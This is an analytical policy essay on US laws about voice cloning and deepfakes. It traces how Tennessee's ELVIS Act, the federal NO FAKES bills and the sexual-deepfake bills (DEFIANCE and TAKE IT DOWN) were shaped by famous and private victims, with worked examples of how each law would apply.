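In the testimony that the trade groups published, no witness describes a clone of their own voice. Metz spoke of the "pain and fear coursing through the creative community" and said a deepfake could destroy a reputation in a moment (Nashville Songwriters Association International, *Landmark ELVIS Act Builds Momentum in Tennessee House*, 2024). Grant, who sings Christian music, said somebody could use her voice to contradict her beliefs (Gospel Music Association, *Natalie Grant Addresses Tennessee House of Representatives*,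 2024). Maher said it pained him to think how someone might distort an artist's message.

These witnesses were spokespersons and, where their own voices were concerned, future victims. The people Grant described as already harmed were teenagers. She said that, as the mother of three daughters, she was terrified by how others had used the technology to exploit teenagers. The bill was not mainly about that problem, and none of the witnesses the trade groups publicised was a teenager.

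The House passed the bill 93–0 on 4 March, and the Senate passed it 30–0 on 7 March (LegiScan's *Votes*). Lee signed it on 21 March in a Nashville honky-tonk, with the country singer Luke Bryan beside him.

### What the act changed

*House Bill No. 2091* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2024) defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the act, so a human mimic's imitation can also fall under the definition.

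Every individual now has a property right in their voice as well as their name, photograph and likeness. The existing liability for using someone's identity in advertising, merchandise or fundraising now covers voices. The act also added two grounds for a lawsuit.

One ground for liability under the Act is publishing, performing, distributing or otherwise making available to the public a person's voice or likeness, if the defendant knew that the person had not authorised it. The defendant doesn't have to sell or advertise anything, which closes a gap in the earlier law that would have protected an anonymous fan who gave a fake song away.

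The other is for supplying tools. Anyone who distributes software or a service is liable if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness and they know the person has not authorised it. A voice model trained to sound only like Drake would fit. A service that clones whatever recording a customer uploads probably wouldn't, because its main purpose isn't to produce any particular person's voice.

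Rodgers reads this more broadly and thinks companies such as OpenAI could be liable, and possibly also Google and Facebook because they offer AI tools. The words "particular, identifiable" make that reading difficult, although no Tennessee court had interpreted them when Rodgers wrote.

Winning plaintiffs can recover their actual losses and any profits the defendant made from the unauthorised use, and a court can order the defendant to stop. The act does not set a minimum award. A violation can also be a Class A misdemeanour, which in Tennessee carries up to 11 months and 29 days in jail.

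Two other changes mainly help the industry. A record company such as Universal can sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract. The act also makes it easier for estates to keep their rights. The right lasts for ten years after death and then continues until the heirs have gone two years without using it commercially. Under the 2024 text, a recording that is still on the market counts as use, so an estate whose records keep selling could hold the right indefinitely. Presley's estate is already relying on the act in a lawsuit against the AI music generator Suno, according to So (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*.

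The act also has a fair-use clause, which covers news and sports reporting, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, along with fleeting or incidental uses. Films can portray real people unless the makers intentionally create the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. But all these exemptions apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment".

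### A voice clone at work

Rodgers briefly considers a private person whose co-worker clones their voice. Suppose this happens to Dana, a warehouse worker in Knoxville. A colleague feeds one of Dana's voicemails into a cloning tool, makes a recording in which Dana seems to insult their manager, and posts it in a group chat with forty co-workers.

Before July 2024 the statute would not have helped Dana, because it didn't cover voices and the colleague wasn't advertising anything. Now Dana has an arguable case. Everyone in the chat recognises the voice, so it is readily identifiable, at least to them, and the statute covers simulated voices. The colleague also knew that Dana had not agreed. Co-workers who forwarded the recording could also be liable if they knew it was fake and unauthorised.

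The colleague could argue that a group chat is not "the public". The act does not define the term, so it is unclear whether forty people would be enough. The colleague might also call the recording a parody, but that is a weak defence if the point was to make people believe it. The maker of the cloning tool is probably not liable, since the tool can copy anyone.

The larger difficulty is that Dana may not recover enough money to justify a lawsuit. If the manager dismissed Dana because of the recording, the lost wages are actual damages, and suing might be worthwhile. If Dana was only humiliated for a month, the provable loss could be small and the colleague's profit is zero, so few lawyers would take the case for a share of the award. A court order might still help if the colleague keeps posting, and Dana could ask a prosecutor to charge the colleague with a misdemeanour.

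In April 2024, police arrested the athletic director of a Maryland high school on suspicion of faking a recording in which the principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Prosecutors had to rely on offences such as theft and disrupting school activities, many of which carried minor penalties. Rodgers thinks the ELVIS Act could have applied if this had happened in Tennessee after the act took effect.

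### The critics and the sponsors

Rothman called adding the voice useful and uncontroversial, though she thought Tennessee's common law probably protected voices already. She was concerned about everything else legislators had added. The Act allows lawsuits over publication in any context, which could include news reports, documentaries, films and books. Newspapers and broadcasters that carry somebody else's unauthorised use could now be liable if they "reasonably should have known" about it, whereas previously they had to actually know.

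Rothman criticized the fair-use clause most sharply. The 1984 act exempted news outright, whereas the 2024 act exempts it only as far as the First Amendment protects it. The clause therefore gives a documentary maker very little beyond what the Constitution already guarantees, and the maker may have to go to court to find out how far that protection extends. Rothman said that the exemptions essentially "don't exist" until a court rules on a particular use, according to Radio X's *Will Tennessee’s New AI Voice Law Have Unintended Consequences* (2024).

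Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, pointed out in the same article that nothing limits the act to AI or deception. He thought a convincing singer in an Elvis tribute band could be liable, and so could even someone who sent a friend an unflattering photo of Presley knowing that the estate disapproved.

The photo example may overstate the act's reach. The act covers anyone who "transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" a likeness, and "otherwise" suggests that the transmission must also be to the public. The tribute band is a better example, because it performs to an audience and the definition of voice includes simulations. Legislators said they didn't intend to cover such bands, but a judge who finds the wording clear might not consider their intent.

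Richard defended the act's exemptions before the House subcommittee, saying that opponents who wanted categorical exemptions were asking for freedom to use people's voices in ways the First Amendment does not protect. His argument has some merit, because with an outright exemption for documentaries, a producer could label a deceptive clone a documentary and escape liability. Without one, however, honest producers can't be sure of their legal position until a court has ruled.

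The sponsors' side answered the charge that this was a law for the music business by saying that it protects all Tennesseans. Rodgers cites two such remarks as evidence of legislative intent. One of them, that the act "applies to everyone", comes from the testimony of Richard, the record companies' lobbyist, so it isn't direct evidence of what legislators intended. The act's text does support the claim, since it gives the right to "every individual" and plaintiffs no longer have to show that their identity has commercial value.

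But this reply doesn't meet the critics' objection. Rothman and Fishman were worried about who can be sued, and a broad right for everyone gives everyone else a broad duty to respect it. Equal legal rights also don't give Dana a record company's means of enforcing them.

### What the song caused

Bloomberg Law's *Elvis Inspires First State AI Protections for Musicians’ Voices* (2024) reports that the act came "largely in response" to "Heart on My Sleeve". The dates are consistent with that account. Legislators had left the voice out of the statute for forty years, even after Bette Midler's victory over Ford, and the earliest draft anyone has described is Waddell's, which he wrote after the song came out.

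Only some of the Act's provisions fit the song. The Act imposes liability without requiring commercial use, covers simulated voices and lets record companies sue, all of which Universal would have wanted in April 2023. Its easier terms for estates would not have helped Drake or The Weeknd, who are both alive. Those terms benefit the heirs of Presley and of any other dead singer whose records still sell.

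There are reasons to doubt that harm to these two stars moved the legislature. Both men come from Toronto, so neither was a constituent of Tennessee legislators, and neither testified. The governor and the music industry also brought the legislature a drafted bill and a list of supporters. Lee talked about Presley and Tennessee's artists, and the witnesses talked about what might happen to them.

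These facts weaken the case that sympathy caused the law more than they weaken the case that the song did. Nashville's music industry could easily imagine the same thing happening to its own singers, and WPLN wrote in January 2024 that the industry was still "haunted" by the song. The fame of the two stars mattered because it made the song a hit, which showed record companies that the public would listen to a clone. A fake of an unknown singer could have been just as convincing without frightening anybody.

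Tennessee would probably have acted without the fake hit, but later. Fake songs in the voices of Nirvana and Amy Winehouse had already worried the industry. Hollywood actors went on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of themselves, and US senators published their own draft on digital replicas that autumn. The tools were also getting cheaper, so another fake hit would have come eventually. But Tennessee's legislature usually meets only from January until spring, so a delay of even a few months could have pushed the bill from the 2024 session to 2025.

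The song was available everywhere, and according to Radio X, at least five other states were considering changes to their publicity laws by April 2024. The song therefore can't explain why Tennessee was first. Tennessee had a large music industry, a willing governor and a statute that needed only one obvious addition, and its legislators had already helped a singer's estate once.

The bill was promoted using Presley's name, 46 years after his death. The song was probably a trigger for it, since nobody is known to have been working on a bill before the song, but the contents come more from the 1984 act and the RIAA's draft.

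Waddell had wanted a state law partly to build momentum in Washington, and the RIAA was already working at both the state and federal levels. On the day Lee announced his bill, five members of the US House introduced the No AI FRAUD Act, a federal bill on the same subject, and Glazier issued a statement supporting it.

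## The NO FAKES bills in Congress

House members introduced the No AI FRAUD Act on the day Governor Lee announced his bill. Three months earlier, in October 2023, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis had published a discussion draft of a Senate counterpart, the NO FAKES Act, to gather comments before formally introducing it. The draft would have given everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness.

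The sponsors illustrated the draft with two celebrity cases, "Heart on My Sleeve" and a dental plan advertisement that used a fake Tom Hanks. Hanks had warned the public about the advertisement less than two weeks earlier, so it almost certainly came too late to prompt the draft. The song is a more likely trigger. In July 2023 the general counsel of Universal Music Group, which had got the song removed, asked a Senate subcommittee chaired by Coons for a federal right of publicity. But the software company Adobe asked for a similar federal right at the same hearing, and Hollywood's actors went on strike two days later. Because so many groups made similar demands that summer, Congress would probably have produced a draft without the song, if a little later.

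The No AI FRAUD Act, led by María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, cited victims in its opening findings, including Drake and The Weeknd, Hanks, and high-school girls in Westfield, New Jersey, whose images someone had used to make fake nudes. It defined likenesses much more broadly than the Senate draft did, covering those made with any technology, and critics pointed out that it could apply to ordinary impressions and sketches. The House never voted on it. In September 2024 Salazar and Dean introduced a House version of NO FAKES instead.

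According to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), by the law firm Manatt, the NO FAKES bill has appeared four times in roughly three years. The Senate texts changed as follows.

| Date | Text | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Discussion draft | Liability for making a replica or knowingly distributing one; the right lasts 70 years after death |
| July 2024 | S. 4875 | Notice and takedown; the right lasts 10 years after death, renewable up to 70 |
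| April 2025 | S. 1367 | Platforms must block repeat uploads; damages of up to $750,000 per work; clearer limits on the liability of toolmakers |
| May 2026 | S. 4591 | Counter-notice for users; exclusions for libraries, archives and educational institutions |
| June 2026 | S. 4591 as the committee amended it | Protection for coincidental resemblance to unknown people; easier terms for the estates of people long dead |

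### The famous witnesses

The English singer FKA twigs testified on the draft before the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee on 30 April 2024. She had spent the past year developing a deepfake of herself that could talk to fans and journalists in several languages, in her own tone of voice, while she worked on her music. She told the senators that songs she had not made were circulating online as collaborations between her and other artists. She was therefore a victim of voice cloning as well as a spokesperson, and she did not object to the technology if she controlled it.

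Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, testified the same day about a more consequential deepfake, a video in which he appeared to urge members to reject the contract that ended their strike. Few people outside Hollywood would recognise him, and his story got much less attention than the singer's.

The country singer Martina McBride testified before another Judiciary subcommittee, chaired by Blackburn, on 21 May 2025. She spoke mostly about dangers to other people, such as scammers who imitate a familiar voice to defraud families and people who manipulate pictures of girls. She also raised the possibility of fake recordings that imitate the voices of artists like her. Like most of the musicians who testified in Nashville, she was mainly a spokesperson and a potential victim.

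The sponsors also had the support of Randy Travis, a country singer who had chosen to use an AI version of his voice. Travis lost most of his speech after a stroke in 2013, and he released a new song with the AI voice in 2024. At McBride's hearing, Klobuchar recalled that Travis had recently joined the senators at an event for the bill, and she praised his use of AI (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*). His case helped the sponsors answer the charge that they opposed the technology, because their bill would allow voice cloning if the singer consented.

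In April 2026, Blackburn and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, met with more than 20 artists who had come to Washington for the Recording Academy's annual lobbying day, according to *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists* (2026), a release from Blackburn's office.

The performers' appearances seem to have done little to speed up the bill. The sponsors introduced it three months after FKA twigs testified, but they had published their draft six months before her testimony. The committee did not vote until thirteen months after McBride appeared. In Tennessee, the committee stage took two weeks with similar witnesses.

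### Scarlett Johansson and Sky

The best-known dispute over a voice in these years began three weeks after FKA twigs testified. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new model using Sky, one of the voices it offered in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Many listeners thought the voice sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

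OpenAI soon withdrew the voice. On 20 May Johansson said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system, that she had refused, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She called for legislation to protect individuals. OpenAI replied that a different actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice, and the *Washington Post* reported that the company had hired that actress months before Altman approached Johansson. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have hired one actress and still wanted Johansson.

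The dispute probably did not change the bill. The same four senators led it before and after. They introduced it on 31 July, ten weeks after Johansson's statement, but they had already held a hearing on their draft. The day they introduced it, the US Copyright Office also published a report recommending a federal law on digital replicas. The main additions to the text, a takedown system and a shorter term of protection after death, do not specifically help an actress with a sound-alike.

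If the dispute had any effect, it was most likely on OpenAI's position. The company endorsed the bill when the senators introduced it, and two months of bad publicity had given it an obvious reason to. But IBM, which had no such dispute, endorsed the bill on the same day, so OpenAI might have done so anyway.

The 2026 text would give Johansson an arguable but difficult claim in a case like this one. Because Sky was computer-generated speech, she would first have to show that it was readily identifiable as her voice. She would also have to show that OpenAI knew it was an unauthorised replica of her, or deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI would answer that it knew the voice belonged to somebody else. Altman's post would be useful evidence for her. California law already gave her a possible claim because of Bette Midler's suit against Ford.

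### What the 2026 bill would do

The right in the 2026 bill is a form of intellectual property, but people cannot sell it while they are alive. They can license it for up to ten years at a time, in a written contract with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For children, the limit is five years, a court must approve the contract, and the licence ends when the child turns 18. Union contracts that cover digital replicas can set other terms.

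After a person's death, the heirs hold the right for ten years. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to seventy years, if they show that they made authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. In June 2026 the committee made renewal considerably easier with an amendment that counts a recording or film still on sale as use. A separate clause lets the heirs of people who died at least ten years before the bill becomes law register the right within 90 days after it takes effect.

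These changes would help estates like Elvis Presley's. The ten years after his death ended in 1987, when the right did not exist, so the May text gave his estate no clear way to renew it. Under the June text, the estate could register, show that his records are on sale, and keep the right until August 2047.

People would be liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public if they knew that it was unauthorised. The 2023 draft would also have made people liable for creating a clone and keeping it private, but the bill would not. The bill applies only to highly realistic, computer-generated representations, so it would not cover the Elvis tribute bands that critics of the ELVIS Act were worried about.

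A supplier of AI tools is liable only if the product is primarily designed to produce replicas of specifically identified people without permission, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that use. This resembles the Tennessee rule and exempts most general-purpose voice and image generators.

#### Notice, takedown and counter-notice

Suppose a video site hosts a clip in which a clone of a singer's voice endorses a diet pill. The singer, or someone acting for her, sends the site a signed notice (an electronic signature is enough) that identifies the clip and states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and not covered by any of the bill's exceptions.

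The site must then remove the clip as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. It must also find and remove later uploads of the same file using a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file that matches only copies of it. If the uploader is anonymous, the singer can ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the site to disclose any identifying information it has. The clerk must issue the subpoena if the paperwork is in order, without a judge first deciding whether the clip breaks the law.

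The main addition in 2026 was a counter-notice, which an uploader can send if they think the removal was a mistake. The requirements are stricter than for the original complaint. The uploader must sign on paper in front of a notary, swear under penalty of perjury, give an address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site sends a copy to the complainant.

If the complainant doesn't sue, the site may restore the clip after at least 14 days. Manatt notes that the sponsors modelled this on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law behind most copyright takedowns. But that law doesn't require a notary, and it gives sites a reason to restore material within 14 working days. NO FAKES lets the site decide whether to restore the clip and sets no deadline.

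#### What a violation costs

A successful plaintiff can recover actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that is larger. The U.S. Senate text sets the fixed sums as follows:

| Defendant | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
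| Any other company or organisation | $25,000 per work |

If each viewing of a clip counts as a display, a careless platform would reach the $750,000 maximum after 150 viewings at $5,000 each.

Courts could add punitive damages for malicious conduct, and a losing defendant would have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees. These remedies would be the bill's main benefit for people like Dana, the warehouse worker in the Tennessee example, who had a claim under the ELVIS Act but little provable loss. With $5,000 guaranteed and legal costs covered, a lawyer might take her case, provided that a group chat of forty co-workers counts as the public.

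A clause that the committee added in June gives private people less protection than celebrities. It shields anyone whose replica resembles a real person purely by coincidence, but only if the real person is unknown to the public or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. The rule is reasonable, since an invented face will always look like somebody. However, it lets a star sue over a coincidental resemblance when a teacher cannot, although the sponsors describe the bill as giving everyone the same right.

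#### The exceptions

The bill exempts replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports reports if they are relevant to the story. It also exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works are exempt, even if partly fictional, unless they create the false impression that the person took part. Fleeting uses and advertisements for exempt works are also exempt. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas. Labelling a clip as AI-made is not a defence.

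The bills' exceptions are wider than those in Tennessee's law, which apply only as far as the First Amendment already protects the speaker. A documentary maker who complied with the federal terms could rely on the statute rather than on the First Amendment.

### How the technology companies came round

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) says the bill takes cues from the ELVIS Act and notes that both let record companies sue on behalf of artists under contract. The direction of influence is less clear, because the senators published their draft three months before Lee announced the ELVIS Act. The RIAA worked on both bills, which would better explain the resemblance.

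Record companies and performers' unions supported a federal right from the start. Platforms and makers of AI tools, which would have to comply with it, needed more persuading, and successive versions of the bill included much that they would have wanted. Under the 2024 version's safe harbour, a platform would not be liable for a replica that it removed promptly after a notice. By 2025, the bill also had a clause under which makers of general-purpose tools would not be liable merely because somebody could misuse their products. YouTube, which Google owns, endorsed the bill that April.

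The 2026 bill added technical fixes for streaming music platforms, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, another release from Blackburn's office. TikTok praised the bill in May. The committee then excluded material that players create inside video games from the takedown rules.

James Q. Wilson's scheme predicts this bargaining when a measure's benefits and costs both fall on organised groups. By June, S&P Global (2026) described a coalition spanning Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. The RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) also names child-safety groups, labour unions and free-speech advocates as allies. SAG-AFTRA published an open letter with more than 16,000 signatures.

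Fame probably helped hold this coalition together, since few companies want to argue in public against a singer's right to her own voice. But the concessions reflect the interests of platforms, studios, labels and estates much more closely than what happened to FKA twigs or Johansson. The part of the technology industry that gained less from the negotiation stayed opposed. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, said the bill would push platforms to remove lawful material, burden users with an unworkable counter-notice process and fail to create one national standard.

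The complaint about a national standard is accurate. The bill would override many future state laws on digital replicas, but it would preserve claims under any state law that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and under all state laws on sexual and election deepfakes. A platform would still have to follow both the federal rule and Tennessee's.

### The free-speech dispute

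Supporters called the committee's approval of the bill on 18 June 2026 unanimous because nobody voted no aloud. But four senators present had reservations, mostly about free speech: Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, and Democrat Alex Padilla. According to Roll Call, Lee said the draft raised "potentially significant concerns regarding free speech", and Padilla thought the new version much improved but wanted its obligations better tailored to streaming services, game developers and platforms of all sizes that host users' uploads. Cruz questioned whether the bill protected AI parody well enough, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

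The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has opposed the bill since well before the 2026 version. In 2025 it objected to the fingerprint filters, which cannot distinguish jokes from other uses, and to the subpoenas, which could unmask an anonymous critic based only on a complainant's claim. Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress*, written for the EFF shortly before the committee vote, that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

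The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, objects to the bills on First Amendment grounds. The amendment allows the government to punish a few traditional categories of speech, such as fraud and defamation, and realistic imitation is not one of them. On this view, a fake that defrauds or defames people is already unlawful, and other fakes are usually protected, as an unflattering cartoon would be.

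Courts have accepted the right of publicity as a restriction on speech for decades, as supporters can point out, but mostly in advertising and merchandise. They have been much more protective of films, songs and books, which the NO FAKES bills would regulate for the first time at federal level.

Much of the argument is about whether the exceptions would work in practice. Satire is exempt, so a satirist would have a good chance of winning in court. But the platform would have to decide whether to remove the work long before a case got there, and it would have little reason to side with the satirist.

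Suppose a platform receives a complaint about a satirical clip and thinks there is a 90% chance that a court would find the clip exempt. If the platform leaves it up, it runs a 10% risk of owing $25,000, an expected cost of $2,500 before legal fees. If a court decided that ignoring the notice showed a lack of good faith, the maximum liability would be $750,000 and the expected cost up to $75,000. A platform rarely earns close to either expected cost from one clip, and taking it down costs almost nothing.

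The bill limits a platform to paying actual losses if it reasonably believes that the material in a complaint is not a digital replica. This limit does not apply if the platform recognises a replica but believes that it is satire. If the platform removes a clip, an uploader who wants it restored must give up any anonymity and wait at least two weeks, which is too long for topical satire.

The best reply to this is the bill's penalties for false complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a clip as unauthorised or as outside the exceptions owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. A studio's lawyers would therefore have to consider parody before sending a notice or risk the penalty. That should discourage careless complaints from companies, which have money to lose. It would do less to deter an angry politician who sincerely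 fails to recognise a parody.

According to Complete Music Update, the EFF also thinks the bill's limits on licences are too weak, so a studio or record label could end up controlling the likeness of the performer the bill is supposed to protect. A new singer with only one offer may well sign away the rights to her voice for ten years to get the contract. In June the committee tightened the rules slightly by requiring living adults to sign for themselves, not through a representative, and by keeping the right out of creditors' hands in a bankruptcy, but neither change helps a singer who signs because she has no other offer.

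### Two objections on the floor

On 30 September 2026 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. He asked whether it might apply to AI images and videos like those President Trump regularly shares, or to satire from sites such as The Onion. Raw Story reported that he offered to work with Blackburn on the text but said, "at least as of now, I object."

Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Her point about scams is sound, but Cruz had not asked about them. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go" AI bill and cited its hearings and committee work. That work shows how long senators had spent on the bill, but not whether they had solved the problem with parody. Neither reply, as reported, addressed how a platform would judge a joke.

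Cruz had already raised his worry about parody in committee, but he still voted for the bill there, so free speech is unlikely to be the whole explanation for his objection. He and Blackburn had been at odds since 2025, when a deal to stop states from regulating AI for five years collapsed. In June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would have combined NO FAKES with child-safety rules and limits on state AI laws. That summer, according to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

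Cruz objected again on 17 November. He risked little by looking unsympathetic on deepfakes because he had already sponsored a law on them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Coons had tried to make the bill about more than celebrities. After the committee vote, he said that everyone deserves to control their voice and likeness, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington" (Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026)). Nobody on the other side disputed this. Three years of testimony from famous witnesses had made the harm easy to accept, but the senators who still had doubts were worried about the remedy, and a singer's testimony has little bearing on that.

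In early December 2026 neither chamber had held a vote on the bill, and it had about a month left before it would expire.

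## Sexual deepfakes in Congress: Taylor Swift and the schoolgirls

Congress has made more progress on sexual deepfakes than on cloned voices. It enacted Ted Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, and the Senate has twice passed the DEFIANCE Act, but the House has never voted on it. The two measures deal with nearly the same harm, but people associate them with different victims. Senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act days after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online, while Cruz presented the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the cause of two schoolgirls, Elliston Berry of Texas and Francesca Mani of New Jersey. The DEFIANCE Act did worse, contrary to what one would expect if harm to a star moved legislators more than harm to a private person, though the victims may not be the reason.

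### The bills that came first

Members of Congress had introduced versions of the SHIELD Act since 2019, years before the Swift deepfakes. The act would have made it a federal crime to distribute real intimate images without consent. Senator Amy Klobuchar led the latest version. It would have punished people who shared the images but placed no duty on platforms, according to *Combatting Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, a National Center on Sexual Exploitation flyer that compares the bills.

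On 5 May 2023 Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat in the House, introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act. It would have made sharing a sexual deepfake a crime and let victims sue anonymously. Senators later split these remedies between two bills. The Hill's *NY Democrat unveils bill to criminalize sharing deepfake porn* reports that Fran Drescher, the president of the actors' union, praised Morelle's bill. The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee the day he introduced it, and ProPublica's *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* lists no later action.

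That June the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, a campaign group, wrote an open letter asking Congress to deal with deepfake pornography, and 60 organisations signed it.

On 20 October 2023, administrators at Westfield High School in New Jersey told Mani, then 14, that male classmates had made and shared fake nudes of her and more than 30 other girls (NBC New York's *Victim of deepfake porn at NJ high school pushes for federal law*). On 16 January 2024, she and her mother joined Morelle in Washington to support his bill, which Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, co-sponsored. "Let's not wait for the next mass incident to make the news," Morelle said, according to his office's *Congressman Joe Morelle Takes Action to End AI Generated Deepfake Pornography* (2024). Eight days later, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread online.

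### The Swift images

On 24 January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Swift began to spread widely on X. One post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours before X suspended the account. Other users kept uploading copies, and on 27 January X blocked searches for Swift's name for two days. Reporters traced the images to online groups whose members used ordinary commercial image generators.

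The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called the images alarming and said that Congress should legislate. She also said that social media companies should enforce their own rules, according to NewsNation's *What to know about how lawmakers are addressing deepfakes* (2024).

People who already had bills used the moment, like Kingdon's surfers. House members had introduced the No AI FRAUD Act two weeks before the images appeared, and a week after they appeared, ABC News reported on it as part of Congress's plan to fight back (Sarnoff (2024), in *Taylor Swift and No AI Fraud Act*). Morelle's bill had 20 co-sponsors when he introduced it in May 2023 (Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*) and ended with 58, including 54 Democrats. Some co-sponsors may have joined because of the Swift images, but the bill never got a hearing.

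Swift does not appear to have asked Congress for anything, so any influence she had on it came from being a victim, not a spokesperson. She did not testify or campaign for a bill. Her best-known comment on AI that year, in September, was about a different fake, an image Donald Trump had shared in which she seemed to endorse him. She wrote that it "really conjured up my fears around AI", according to Proskauer's *Taylor Swift and Congress Have “Bad Blood” with AI Deepfakes* (2024). She used the post to endorse Kamala Harris and did not call for a law.

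### Six days to a bill

On 30 January 2024 Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the DEFIANCE Act with Klobuchar and two Republicans, Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley. Durbin and Graham's summary of the bill, *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, gives the Swift images as its example of how people use deepfakes to harass women.

The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, which helped to write the bill, said in *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) that private victims had come to it with their stories, that this had led to the 2023 letter, and that the letter "along with the recent news regarding Taylor Swift" had pushed Congress to act. A campaign group has an interest in stressing its own work. Still, six days is very little time to write a bill in consultation with victims, even though the sponsors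 could adapt the 2022 federal law on real intimate images, as Robertson (2024) noted in The Verge. Without a dated draft, it is hard to say how much text existed on 24 January. The images most likely determined when the bill was introduced but not much else.

The bill's main provision, a right to sue, also fits Swift's case rather badly, because she could already afford lawyers but didn't have the names of the people to sue. It is a much better fit for a woman the association called Alexis Jones, a pseudonym. After she refused a date with a man at her gym, he made fake pornography of her, showed it to other members and posted it on Instagram. She knew who he was, but a lawyer told her that what he had done was legal.

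Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on 7 March. She was a famous victim too, and had seen a sexual deepfake of herself.

When Durbin asked the Senate to pass the bill on 12 June, he no longer talked about Swift. He described the experiences of Ocasio-Cortez and at least 22 students at an Illinois high school, including two girls whose prom photograph somebody had altered to remove their clothes. His speech, in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), mentions singers only in a general remark about prominent women. Cynthia Lummis objected that the bill would expose platforms to lawsuits. Durbin replied that it created no liability for platforms and applied only to people who knew, or recklessly ignored, that the victim had not consented. The Senate passed the bill on 23 July, but it lapsed in the House.

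### Elliston Berry and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Berry was also 14 when, on 2 October 2023, she woke to frantic messages from a friend in Aledo, Texas. A classmate had used AI to turn her photographs into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Within a day, altered pictures of nine girls were circulating, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). The school identified the boy within a week but did not tell the families his name because he was a minor.

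Her mother, Anna McAdams, wrote to Snapchat, but the company answered neither her nor a warrant from the sheriff. In December she began contacting politicians. Cruz's office replied in April 2024 and later brought her to Washington. His staff then called Snapchat, and the images came down within an hour (FOX 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes new legislation*), after eight and a half months online.

Cruz called Berry "the impetus for this bill" and, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, also said that her experience led him to draft it. This would make her a trigger, but the dates leave some room for doubt. The family met Cruz's staff about eight and a half months after 2 October, in mid-June 2024, and Lummis had already praised "the Cruz-Klobuchar bill" on the Senate floor on 12 June. A draft was therefore circulating in the Senate around the time of that meeting or before it,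 although Cruz's office had known of the case since April.

The text also had more than one origin. Cruz told the Senate that its criminal provisions followed, word for word, language that senators had negotiated for the SHIELD Act. He added deepfakes and a duty on platforms to remove images when a victim complains. That duty matches what happened to Berry almost exactly, so her case probably did trigger it, but the criminal provisions came from the earlier bill.

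At a Senate field hearing in Dallas, McAdams said, "If we had been Taylor Swift, they would have come down immediately" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*). This wasn't quite true, since tens of millions of people saw the Swift post before X acted. But the Swift post came down after 17 hours and the images in McAdams's case after eight and a half months, a large enough difference to support her point, which Cruz repeated. Without a case as well known as Swift's, he would have had more trouble explaining what ordinary victims were missing.

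Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024 with eleven other senators, including Lummis. Klobuchar was by then sponsoring three bills on intimate images. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Leads Colleagues in Unveiling Landmark Bill to Protect Victims* argued that the existing right to sue was impractical because lawsuits are slow and expensive and victims often don't know who posted the image. The committee approved the bill unanimously in July.

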